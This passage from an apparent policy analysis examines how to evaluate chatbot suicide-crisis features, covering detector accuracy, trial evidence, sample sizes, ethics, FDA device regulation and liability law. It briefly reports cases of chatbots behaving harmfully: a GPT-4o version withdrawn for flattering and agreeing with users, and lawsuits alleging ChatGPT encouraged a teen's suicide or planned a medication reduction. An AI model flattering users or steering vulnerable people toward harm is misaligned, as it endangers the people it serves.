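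| K-Bench | Secret test cases, some of them without any risk | Real users at risk |
| VEILED-SH | Indirect and local expressions | Longer conversations, other countries, and a larger panel of practitioners |
| Kalinich and colleagues | Clinicians and models doing the same task | Real chatbot users, and a realistic share of people at risk |
| OpenAI's scores | Clinicians' ratings of difficult replies | An independent reference standard, and results by age group and language |
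| Anthropic's scores | Some real conversations | An independent reference standard, results by group, and figures for the banner's classifier |

Sensitivity would be the hardest figure to obtain. In the earlier example, 150 of the nearly 989,000 people the detector didn't flag were at risk, or about one in 6,600. If clinicians read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random, they could expect to find only one or two missed cases, far too few to estimate a miss rate.

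A company can make the search more efficient by sampling unevenly. Clinicians could read many conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold and fewer with very low scores, and statisticians could then weight the results to represent all users. The low-scoring group still needs a reasonable sample, because conversations in unfamiliar slang or less common languages are likely to score low.

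Measuring sensitivity requires a manageable number of confirmed cases. A simple random sample would need roughly 140 people who are truly at risk to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Separate estimates for teenagers and adults in ten languages would require 20 such samples, or about 2,800 people. Uneven sampling would raise those numbers, but probably more than 10,000 ChatGPT users an hour show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finding enough cases would take longer in languages with fewer users.

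Privacy is the more serious obstacle, since clinicians would have to read intimate conversations, including many from people who were never in danger. Participants at the March workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive data and let researchers use it. The third party could also choose the sample and appoint the clinicians, so the company selling the detector wouldn't decide what counts as a miss.

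## Testing whether the intervention helps

A detector could find every user at risk and still help nobody if users closed the banner and their friends didn't read the alerts. To show that a crisis feature works, a company has to compare people who get it with similar people who don't. Makers of depression apps have run such trials for years, but none of the large chatbot companies has published one for a helpline banner, a safety summary or a contact alert.

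### What the FDA expects of a trial

In its November 2025 briefing, the FDA described the trials it usually expects for mental health software, in which researchers randomly assign participants to the product or a control. The control may be another treatment or a sham, which is software that looks and feels like the product but lacks the part meant to help. People in mental health studies often improve whatever they receive, so a trial without a good control can make a useless app look effective.

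The sham app should take as much time and be as easy to use as the real one, so that participants can't guess which they have (blinding). The FDA also wants makers to limit bias among the staff and have someone independent check the blinding before the main trial begins.

The maker must choose the endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, before seeing any results. Otherwise it could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that improved. The endpoint should also represent a clinically meaningful improvement, so high user ratings wouldn't be enough.

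The FDA's outside advisers wanted trials of therapy chatbots to exclude as few people as possible, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Crisis features are meant for suicidal people, whom the maker of a depression app may be tempted to leave out of a trial. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (2026) describes how two trials, one for sailors and one for veterans, kept such people in. If a participant's questionnaire answers passed a set threshold, the system alerted licensed clinicians on the research team, who contacted the person.

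### How Rejoyn met the standard

Rejoyn is a prescription app for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, patients do memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and take short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The FDA cleared it in March 2024.

In the main trial, Mirai, researchers randomly assigned 386 people to Rejoyn or a sham app. The sham had no lessons, and its memory exercises were the same length as Rejoyn's but used shapes instead of faces. According to Otsuka, Rejoyn's maker, independent raters scored each participant's depression on a 60-point scale without knowing which app the person had. The average score at the start was about 28.

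| Analysis | Change with Rejoyn | Change with sham | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance: the 354 people who used their app and had a later assessment | −9.03 | −7.25 | −1.78 | 0.0568 |
| All 386 people | −8.78 | −6.66 | −2.12 | 0.0211 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. It was just above the 0.049 threshold Otsuka had set for the first analysis, so the trial missed its primary endpoint. The FDA cleared Rejoyn anyway. The app group did better in the analysis of all 386 people, on patients' own ratings and on the investigators' overall ratings, but the researchers had not adjusted these results for the number of tests they ran.

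The sham group improved about four-fifths as much as the Rejoyn group. Without a control group, Otsuka could have reported a nine-point improvement for an app that probably adds about two points. A chatbot company could similarly overstate a banner's effect by reporting that most users felt better the day after they saw it, because many crises ease within a day anyway.

Mirai can't show whether Rejoyn affects suicide risk. During treatment, six people in the Rejoyn group and nine in the sham group reported clinically important suicidality, which is too few for a useful comparison. According to its labelling for patients and doctors, Rejoyn doesn't monitor symptoms and can't alert the prescriber. So although Mirai is a good model of how to test a treatment, it didn't test anything like a contact alert.

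### Why the Therabot trial doesn't transfer to a banner

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist, published in 2025, tested Therabot. Researchers at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

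This is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot can relieve depression over a month. A sham-controlled trial would give stronger evidence, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment and don't expect to improve.

We can infer almost nothing about helpline banners from this result. Therabot's users spent hours in conversation with it, while a banner takes a few seconds to read and refers the person elsewhere for help. The trial also measured symptoms over weeks, not whether people got through an immediate crisis, which is the purpose of a banner. The trial is more relevant to the trained reply, which is at least conversational. But Therabot's developers built it for therapy and reviewed its messages during the trial, and ChatGPT's makers do neither for ordinary chats.

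### The Koko trial

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) provides the nearest direct evidence for a crisis feature. The trial tested an addition to Koko, then an app on which anonymous users helped each other with stressful situations. Morris co-founded Koko.

The system randomly assigned all 39,450 people who signed up over about six weeks in 2017. A classifier then checked what they posted, and three human moderators reviewed the posts it was unsure about. The trial included the 1,580 users flagged as possibly in crisis, all of whom saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

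The app also asked the 775 flagged users in the treatment group how likely they were to use those services. Only 21.8% of those who later answered the follow-up survey had said "very likely". Users who didn't say this could choose from a menu of common reasons for not calling, and the app responded to each reason in two or three sentences. For example, it told people who feared a visit from the police that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

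Hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23%. On these figures, the app would have to show the extra messages to about 11 people for one more person to use a crisis service.

Only 652 of the 1,580 people (41.3%) answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates of service use would be 20.5% and 16.1%, and about 23 people would need to receive the intervention for one more to use a service. People at high risk, who matter most here, were slightly less likely to reply, so the trial may be least informative about them.

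The outcome was also self-reported. Among users who had told the app that it had flagged them by mistake, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis after all and hadn't wanted to admit it. That is plausible, but some may equally have ticked "yes" without calling anyone, and the app had no record of calls to check against.

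Both groups saw the helplines, so the trial compared a more persuasive banner with an ordinary one. It can't show whether an ordinary banner is better than none, and it didn't measure suicide attempts.

### When researchers measured clicks

A Dutch trial inspired by Koko avoided the problem of self-report (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). The researchers recruited people who had taken an anonymous self-test on the national helpline's website and who had severe suicidal thoughts but little wish to contact the helpline. They asked participants why they were reluctant, then randomly assigned 1,222 people to receive either a message that addressed their reason or the site's standard advice.

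Van der Burgt and colleagues found that the tailored message didn't lead more people to click through to the helpline. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who saw it clicked through, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the standard advice, a difference well within chance. Yet people who had read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to make contact later, so measuring only stated intentions would have made the message look successful.

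The two trials don't flatly contradict each other. Koko's users were mostly young people on a peer support app, while the Dutch participants had already found a helpline's website and decided against contacting it. Clicks are also an imperfect measure, since someone who doesn't click might still call the next day. Still, the Dutch result is a good reason to distrust any claim about a crisis feature that is based on users' self-reports.

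The click rate in the trial is encouraging for plain banners. About a third of each group clicked the helpline link, while fewer than 10% of people who take the ordinary self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A clear choice at the right moment may matter more than the wording before it, although people who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click.

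### Whether helplines help

A banner can only work as well as the service it leads to. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them on helplines and other phone or text crisis services. People were consistently less distressed after speaking or writing to a counsellor. In one large study of a US crisis chat, 45% of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end of the conversation.

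Most of these studies compared the same people before and after a conversation, with no control group. Some callers would have calmed down anyway, and those who hang up in anger rarely fill in a survey. Spahn and colleagues call for more randomised trials where feasible. An acceptable control is hard to find because no helpline wants to leave half its callers unanswered.

Stronger evidence came in April 2026, when researchers led by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School examined suicides after the United States launched the 988 number in July 2022. They used death records from before the launch to project the number of suicides expected without it (AJMC, 2026). Between the launch and the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides*.

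*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that youth suicide deaths were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below in the ten where they rose least. The researchers saw no similar change in England. The gap between states suggests that 988 saved lives. But deaths were also well below projection where calls rose only modestly, so something else probably explains much of the shortfall.

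Even if 988 works very well, a chatbot's banner deserves credit only for callers who wouldn't have called without it. Nobody knows how many there are. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023) that researchers had rarely examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically.

### Alerts to parents and friends

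OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. That is a sensible reason to try the feature, but having close friends is different from having one of them get an automated message about you. OpenAI has published no results on what happens after it sends such a message.

The closest study of alerts, *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 217 parents within two weeks of an alert from MMGuardian. The app scans a child's messages, searches and social media and warns parents about possible suicide risk. For about 32% of the parents, the alert was the first sign that their child might be at risk. Parents commonly responded by telling the child they loved them and asking what was going on, and about 72% said the alert had brought them closer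 to their child.

These results are promising, but the researchers didn't ask the children, and a parent may feel closer to a teenager who feels spied on. The parents had also paid for a monitoring app. The survey left out those who weren't worried by the alert, so the 72% can't show how families cope with obvious false alarms. It also didn't compare these parents with others who received no alert.

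Burke and colleagues cite research in which 35 to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents. They warn that a young person who finds a parent's reaction hurtful may be at greater risk and less likely to confide again. An alert to parents takes the decision to confide away from the teenager, so the parents' first reaction may matter even more.

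Adults have similar concerns. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (2026), people who had experienced psychosis discussed software that would warn relatives of a relapse. They insisted on consent, and some thought alerts could do harm if the family was unsupportive. One worried about frightening a spouse. Trusted Contact meets the demand for consent better than parent alerts do, because the user chooses the contact, but their relationship can worsen afterward.

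### Harms that a trial could miss

Among Koko users who said they were unlikely to use a crisis service, 42.5% gave fear of the police as a reason. Koko could reassure them that police visits are rare. Meta would find it harder to say this about Meta AI once the chatbot can itself refer users to emergency services, because the police could then arrive without the user calling anyone. Meta hasn't published how often such visits help or do harm.

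The hardest harm to measure is that some users stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. If a company compares flagged users who have contact alerts with flagged users who don't, the trial will leave out the people harmed in this way, because users who have learned to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot will never be flagged. If those people are the ones at greatest risk, leaving them out might even make the feature look better.

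To find out whether a crisis feature discourages people from disclosing a crisis, the company would have to assign users to groups before any crisis and follow all of them, flagged or not. Koko assigned people at sign-up, but its two versions were identical until the flag, so neither could discourage anyone from posting. Trusted Contact users know about the alerts from the day they set them up. If they are flagged less often, they could be doing better or saying less, and the company would need interviews or health records to determine which.

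An alert could also make the feature look worse than it is. If a friend who gets the alert takes the user to hospital after a suicide attempt, the hospital may record an attempt that would otherwise have gone uncounted. Interviewers who don't know which group each person was in would get a fairer count.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suicide attempts are rare even among people whom a detector has flagged, so a trial that counts them has to be very large. Assume that 1% of flagged users attempt suicide within a month, and that the feature cuts this to 0.8%. Both rates are assumptions chosen for the example. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, or arm, is:

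n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.008. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called its power.

n = 7.84 × 0.017836 ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 35,000 people per arm.

With 35,000 people in each arm, the researchers would expect 350 attempts without the feature and 280 with it, so the result would depend on a difference of 70 attempts among 70,000 people.

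Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the size of the trial needed. If the feature cut attempts only to 0.9%, the trial would need about 148,000 people per arm. If it kept the original effect but only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, as in the Koko trial, the company would have to enrol about 85,000 per arm, and the missing answers might still bias the result. A trial that counted deaths would need about 880,000 per arm if one attempt in 25 were fatal.

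A one-fifth cut may also be optimistic. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* (2025) found that none of the recent large randomised trials it reviewed had reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts, even though they tested much more than an on-screen notice. One app had no overall effect on attempts but seemed to help young people who had recently made one, so a trial can show no average effect even when a smaller group benefits.

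OpenAI could find 70,000 people, about 4% of the roughly 1.8 million ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of risk each week. Recruiting for a trial of Trusted Contact would take longer. If 1% of users had set it up, about 18,000 of those at-risk users would be eligible each week, and if a tenth of them agreed to take part, recruitment would take about nine months. A start-up with 100,000 weekly users and the same share at risk would see only 150 such people a week, so recruiting 70,000 would take about nine years even if everyone agreed and nobody appeared twice.

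### Designs that companies could use

A company doesn't have to start with a trial of suicide attempts. Several cheaper designs would answer part of the question.

| Design | How it would work | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised wording | Users see different versions of a banner, all with the same helplines. | Which version leads more people to make contact | It can't show whether any banner is better than none. |
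| Randomised invitation | The company invites a random half of users to set up a trusted contact. | The effect of offering the feature, including on what users disclose | Few may accept, which dilutes the effect. |
| Staggered rollout | Regions get the feature in random order. | Changes in hospital visits or deaths across a whole population | Few regions, and other events can affect the figures. |
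| Intermediate outcome | Researchers count helpline contacts, or ask whether the friend got in touch. | An answer from a few thousand people | More contact may not mean fewer attempts. |

Helpline contact is the most practical outcome to test first. If 10% of flagged users now contact a helpline and a better banner would raise this to 12%, a trial needs about 3,800 people per arm. The same start-up could recruit that many in about a year. The company should work with the helpline to count actual contacts, because the Dutch trial shows how much intentions and actions can differ.

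For contact alerts, the first useful outcome to measure is whether the friend reads the message and speaks to the user, and how soon. A company could measure this cheaply by surveying both people. If most friends didn't see the alert until morning, the company would know the feature needed work without running a trial of 70,000 people.

Early tests of safety summaries would not need to measure real outcomes. OpenAI could turn the summaries on for a random half of consenting users and have clinicians judge the chatbot's later replies without knowing which group each user was in. The same method would work for testing new versions of the trained reply.

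Of these designs, only a staggered rollout might detect an effect on deaths. The FDA asked its advisers about large trials that randomise whole groups. Companies often launch features gradually anyway, as Meta did when it began its parent alerts in four countries. If they randomised the order in which parts of a country got a feature, researchers would learn far more at little cost. The design suits a banner that everyone can see better than a contact alert, because an alert that few people have set up would hardly change a state's suicide rate.

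### The ethics of withholding a safety feature

Many people will object to a trial that gives half of its suicidal users no safety feature. The objection is strong for helpline contacts, which are cheap, familiar and unlikely to do harm. A trial should give those contacts to everyone and randomise only any additional features, as Koko's trial did.

The objection to using a control group is much weaker for contact alerts, because nobody yet knows whether they do more good than harm. A company that sends them to everyone is also experimenting on its users, and it will learn less without a control group. Users who have already set up Trusted Contact may be relying on it, so OpenAI shouldn't switch it off for a random half of them, least of all without telling them. It could ethically randomise who gets an invitation to set it up, or which areas get a new version first, with an independent board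 that can stop the trial if one group does clearly worse.

Consent is harder to arrange. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, but they didn't know they were in this trial. A Harvard ethics board approved the analysis of the anonymous data, and Jaroszewski and colleagues left open how much users should be told. Koko later drew heavy criticism for using AI to help write the supportive messages its users sent each other. Motherboard reports that Koko eventually abandoned that system, and that reporters then questioned Morris about the second randomised test of crisis resources, by Cohen and colleagues.

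The Dutch researchers asked for consent first, and anyone who declined went straight to the ordinary self-test. A chatbot company could ask even earlier, when a user opens an account or names a trusted contact, so that nobody has to read a consent form during a crisis. The company would also need the contact's consent, since that person may have to answer questions about a friend's crisis.

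## Predicting how device status would change what AI companies build

No regulator has treated a crisis feature in a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device, so nobody has seen how OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta would respond. The best evidence comes from the lawsuits that chatbot makers now face and from smaller mental health companies, some of which have already changed or withdrawn products because of regulation. Predictions that go beyond this evidence are inferences from what each choice would cost the companies.

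### Removing or weakening the detector

A classifier that detects suicide risk is strong evidence of a medical purpose, so a company facing a long device application might remove it and keep only the reply the chatbot was trained to give. Users would then lose every banner and alert that the classifier triggers.

There is no public record of a large chatbot company leaving out crisis features because of device law. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes a small company, Earkick, that did not design its chatbot for suicide prevention. This made its chief executive nervous once people used the chatbot like a therapist. Earkick shows that a company can sell a mental health chatbot without designing it for suicide prevention, but not that device law would cause others to do so.

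The risk of lawsuits gives companies reasons both to look for signs of danger in chats and to avoid looking. A detector's flags can be used to prove that the company knew about a danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence would be much harder to make if a classifier had flagged his chats. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's own system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in.

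A company without a detector would face the opposite accusation, that it did too little. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a parent's claim that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent a child's death. A jury might judge a company even more harshly if it had offered a safeguard and then removed it to avoid regulation. Some state laws also require chatbot companies to publish crisis protocols.

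Companies are therefore more likely to weaken crisis features quietly than to remove them. If a company raised its classifier's threshold, it would need fewer reviewers and send fewer mistaken alerts, but it would miss more crises. Outsiders would probably not notice unless the company had to publish its miss rate.

### Changing the description

Companies already choose their words to avoid device law. Sonar Mental Health told TechInformed that it provides "youth wellbeing coaching and care navigation" and does not diagnose or offer psychotherapy. Its software flags possible risk in students' messages, and its protocols can include notifying an emergency contact or the school. This resembles a contact alert, although a human coach writes every message and asks the student about safety directly.

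According to Shastri, Earkick adopted the word "therapist" after users put it in their reviews, then dropped therapy and medical terms from its description in autumn 2025. The new wording did not change what the chatbot could do for someone in crisis.

A disclaimer can also appear beside a bold claim. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved three products from Woebot, a therapy chatbot. The same document claims that Woebot forms a bond with users comparable to the one between patients and human therapists.

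In the United States, a disclaimer does not decide whether a product is a medical device. Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device security consultancy, told TechInformed that a claim to prevent self-harm is a medical claim. Drug and Device Law Blog's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026), written for lawyers who defend manufacturers, warns that disclaimers alone may not settle who is liable for bad health advice either.

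Vaguer wording could still do harm. If OpenAI left the word "suicide" out of a message to a trusted contact, that person might not realise how soon they need to call.

### Relying on a fixed banner

A company could train its model to stop discussing suicide and show the same notice whenever the subject comes up. Fixed text is easy to test and stays the same when the company replaces its model. It would also give the company a simple defense in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help.

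That defence also shows the weakness of a fixed banner, since a person can see a helpline number many times and never call. A good reply might calm such a person or help them think of someone to tell. But a badly trained model can encourage suicide, a risk that a fixed banner avoids.

It is reasonable to predict that device law would lead small companies to replace conversation with a banner if they can't afford to retest a conversational model after each update. No company has said that the law would make it do this.

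### Flagging too many people

A company has a reason to flag too much if missed crises cost it more than false alarms. Let p be the chance that a user is in danger, M the cost to the company of a missed crisis and F the cost of a false alarm. The company saves money by flagging the user when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed crisis is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being in danger. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. That is below OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of risk, so a company that knew nothing else about its users would flag everyone.

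Device status would probably increase M, because a missed crisis could lead not only to a lawsuit but also to a report to the FDA, a recall or new testing. It might increase F much less, since few people sue over a needless call from a friend. None of the large companies has said how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed crisis.

The FDA could counter this by setting a minimum specificity or PPV for alerts. A company could then no longer reduce missed crises just by alerting more families.

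### Withholding features and slowing updates

Strict rules have already led some companies to keep products out of certain places. Shastri reports that some therapy apps blocked users in states with bans. In Illinois, people who tried to download Ash, the wellness chatbot, instead saw a message asking them to email their legislators. Facebook had earlier kept its suicide detection out of the EU because of privacy law.

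OpenAI would be more likely to withhold one feature from a large market than to withdraw ChatGPT over it, so people there would keep confiding in the chatbot without the alert. But such delays can be short. Apple launched its ECG app in the United States in December 2018 and in much of Europe the following March, once it had the necessary approval.

Slower updates could also leave people with worse chatbots. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 less than four months later. The newer model failed far less often in the company's longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The FDA aims to decide De Novo requests within 150 days, so a review of the whole chatbot could have kept users on the older model for about five more months.

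Some updates should be delayed, though. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. A required test of crisis conversations might have stopped that release, but only if it measured excessive agreement. Whether slower updates help or harm therefore depends on which updates a review would delay, and nobody has measured that.

### Moving detection into a separate classifier

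The most useful response would be for companies to put crisis detection in a separate classifier and submit only that to the FDA, so they could update the main model without a new submission. A start-up could also sell one authorised detector to several chatbot companies, so small developers would not have to build their own.

Claude's banner and Trusted Contact already rely on separate detection, so this would be a fairly small change. But a company might advertise an "FDA-authorised" detector while doing little to test the model that talks to the user for hours. It might also neglect the model's own ability to recognise a crisis, leaving users less protected when the detector misses one. The FDA could require the company to state exactly which function the agency had reviewed.

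### What happened to Woebot

Woebot is the best-known case of a mental health chatbot closing after a struggle with device regulation. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the company launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to another of the company's products, WB001, for postpartum depression. This designation offers a company faster advice and review but does not allow it to sell the product.

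The company closed its nonprescription app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, which were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also not explained how to test products based on large language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports Darcy's view that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it. She kept a team of nine to work on a new product that would avoid the FDA.

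This is good evidence that authorisation can be too expensive for a small company. It is weaker evidence that the FDA alone caused the closure, because the account comes from the founder and because free general-purpose chatbots had become strong competitors. We can also infer little from it about OpenAI, which could easily pay for a trial that would ruin a start-up.

Some founders stop for other reasons. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the wellness chatbot Yara AI, closed it because he thought AI became dangerous when someone in crisis reached out. If a regulator's questions lead other companies to the same conclusion earlier, some closures will be beneficial.

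Former Woebot users can still talk to ChatGPT about anxiety. If device law applies only to products whose makers state a medical purpose, it may drive specialised chatbots off the market and move their users to general-purpose ones that no health regulator has reviewed.

### What device status could improve

A company now has little reason to measure how many crises its detector misses. If it publishes a bad result, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will quote it, while a competitor that measures nothing gives them nothing to quote. An FDA review would change this, because a company could not sell the detector without providing its miss rate, and someone outside the company would check that number.

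Having to report deaths would also make it harder for companies to keep repeated failures private and give them more reason to fix a fault after the first case.

The rules for one type of glucose monitor show what a common standard might look like. Lawyer Andrew Tauber (2024) explains that the FDA requires robust clinical data on accuracy in the people who will use the monitor, study results that meet set performance levels, and labelling that covers specified topics. Similar controls for suicide-risk detectors would let buyers compare products, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can now each choose a different test.

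The first applicant would pay most of the cost of creating that standard, and competitors could then use the cheaper 510(k) route. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that no company wants to go first.

The FDA has a pilot programme, TEMPO, that could reduce this problem. It lets companies sell devices without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. A similar arrangement for crisis detectors would help a company gather evidence before it paid for a full application. The FDA also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

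### The lawsuits companies face now

Families have sued OpenAI mainly in California. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. In one, Charbel Habib alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to suicide. He told KQED that the chatbot had made Mathias believe someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the case, announced it alongside two others in October.

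The families allege different failures. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, whereas the parent in Washenko's report says the chatbot did too little to prevent a death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case outside mental health, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned how she would reduce her medication.

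State governments have sued as well. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also object that it released successive models without enough safety testing. Cases like these may discourage companies from describing their crisis features in detail, because a state could later call those descriptions false.

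These cases against OpenAI are unresolved. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the families did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, suing the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, a requirement for strict product liability. The two companies agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

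### When FDA approval blocks an injury claim

Most of the families' claims rest on state law, such as negligence or strict liability for a defective product. A 1976 federal statute stops states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. This restriction, called pre-emption, can block a lawsuit because courts treat a state's negligence and product liability rules as requirements too.

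In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), a case before the U.S. Supreme Court, a patient had needed emergency surgery after a pacemaker failed. Medtronic had sold the pacemaker through the 510(k) route. Johnson (2026) explains in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that the court reasoned that the FDA uses this route to check whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. The FDA had therefore set no safety requirements for the pacemaker that could override state law, so the patient could sue.

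Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval after examining its safety and effectiveness in detail. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law blocked claims challenging the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in its approved form.

For example, suppose the FDA gave premarket approval to a contact alert that triggers at a score of 0.80, and a user whose chats scored 0.75 later died. The user's parents probably could not argue that state law required a threshold of 0.70. But if the company had secretly raised the threshold to 0.90 and the user had scored 0.85, they could argue that the company broke the federal requirement. The Supreme Court has left room for such "parallel" claims but has not fully explained their limits.

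### Where De Novo fits

A crisis detector would most likely use the FDA's De Novo route, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether De Novo authorization blocks injury claims. In July 2024, a federal court in Louisiana became the first to hold that it can. The plaintiff in Dickson v. Dexcom had challenged the safety and labelling of a glucose monitor, and the court found that the FDA's special controls were specific enough to override her state-law claims.

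The judge let her try again with a claim that Dexcom should have updated its warnings. In a second post, Tauber (2024) reports that the plaintiff lost because she could not point to enough new information about the risk, and reports of injuries were not enough by themselves. If other courts agreed, a family might not win just by showing that a chatbot company had received many complaints about missed crises.

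Tauber, who writes for the same defence-side blog, welcomes the main ruling. Bexis (2018) had argued for this result on the blog, because a De Novo applicant must give reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective. This makes De Novo look more like premarket approval than 510(k) clearance.

Other courts may not follow Louisiana. According to FMG Law, the federal court in Desch v. Merz declined to find pre-emption based on the De Novo documents before it. Johnson points out that special controls apply to a whole type of device, including later products that use the 510(k) route and normally get no such protection. *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024) predicts, though not with certainty, that the Supreme Court would reject pre-emption for De Novo devices.

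Johnson's point is stronger. If special controls alone could block claims, patients would lose most of the protection that Lohr left them whenever a 510(k) device had such controls. A Utah court accepted that result in 2019, but most courts have not.

### Whether authorisation would shield chatbot companies

Many people fear that a company could pass a quick review and then use it as a defense when injured users sue. The Breakthrough Devices Program, which Woebot's maker had entered, makes this fear more realistic. The program covers promising devices for life-threatening conditions, so a suicide-risk detector might well qualify. Under it, the FDA can accept more flexible studies and let a company collect some of its evidence after launch. By August 2025 the FDA had designated almost 1,200 products, and at least 160 were on sale.

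Johnson argues that companies should not get both faster review and immunity from lawsuits. Tschider similarly argues that if the FDA can't reasonably reduce the risk of injury from AI devices, injured patients should be able to recover damages in court. This concern is especially strong for crisis detectors because the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before they are sold.

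The shield from lawsuits would be much narrower if the FDA authorised only a classifier. A family could still sue over what ChatGPT wrote, since the FDA would not have reviewed its replies, and many current lawsuits concern the conversation. The shield would be widest if the FDA gave premarket approval to a whole assistant, including its replies.

In the EU, a notified body's certificate does not block an injured person's claim. New product liability rules there apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and help claimants obtain evidence from manufacturers. Clifford Chance's *AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) warns that a manufacturer may remain liable for behaviour that an AI device develops after sale. The EU therefore combines review before sale with the threat of lawsuits afterwards, and Congress could do the same by amending the 1976 statute.

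### What a company would choose

A simple comparison shows how these incentives could combine. The figures are invented costs in millions of dollars a year for one company:

- Lawsuits and lost trust cost 50 without a detector, 35 with an unreviewed one and 30 with an authorised one.
- A detector costs 10 to build and run.
- Authorisation costs 20 for a detector alone or 70 for a whole assistant.
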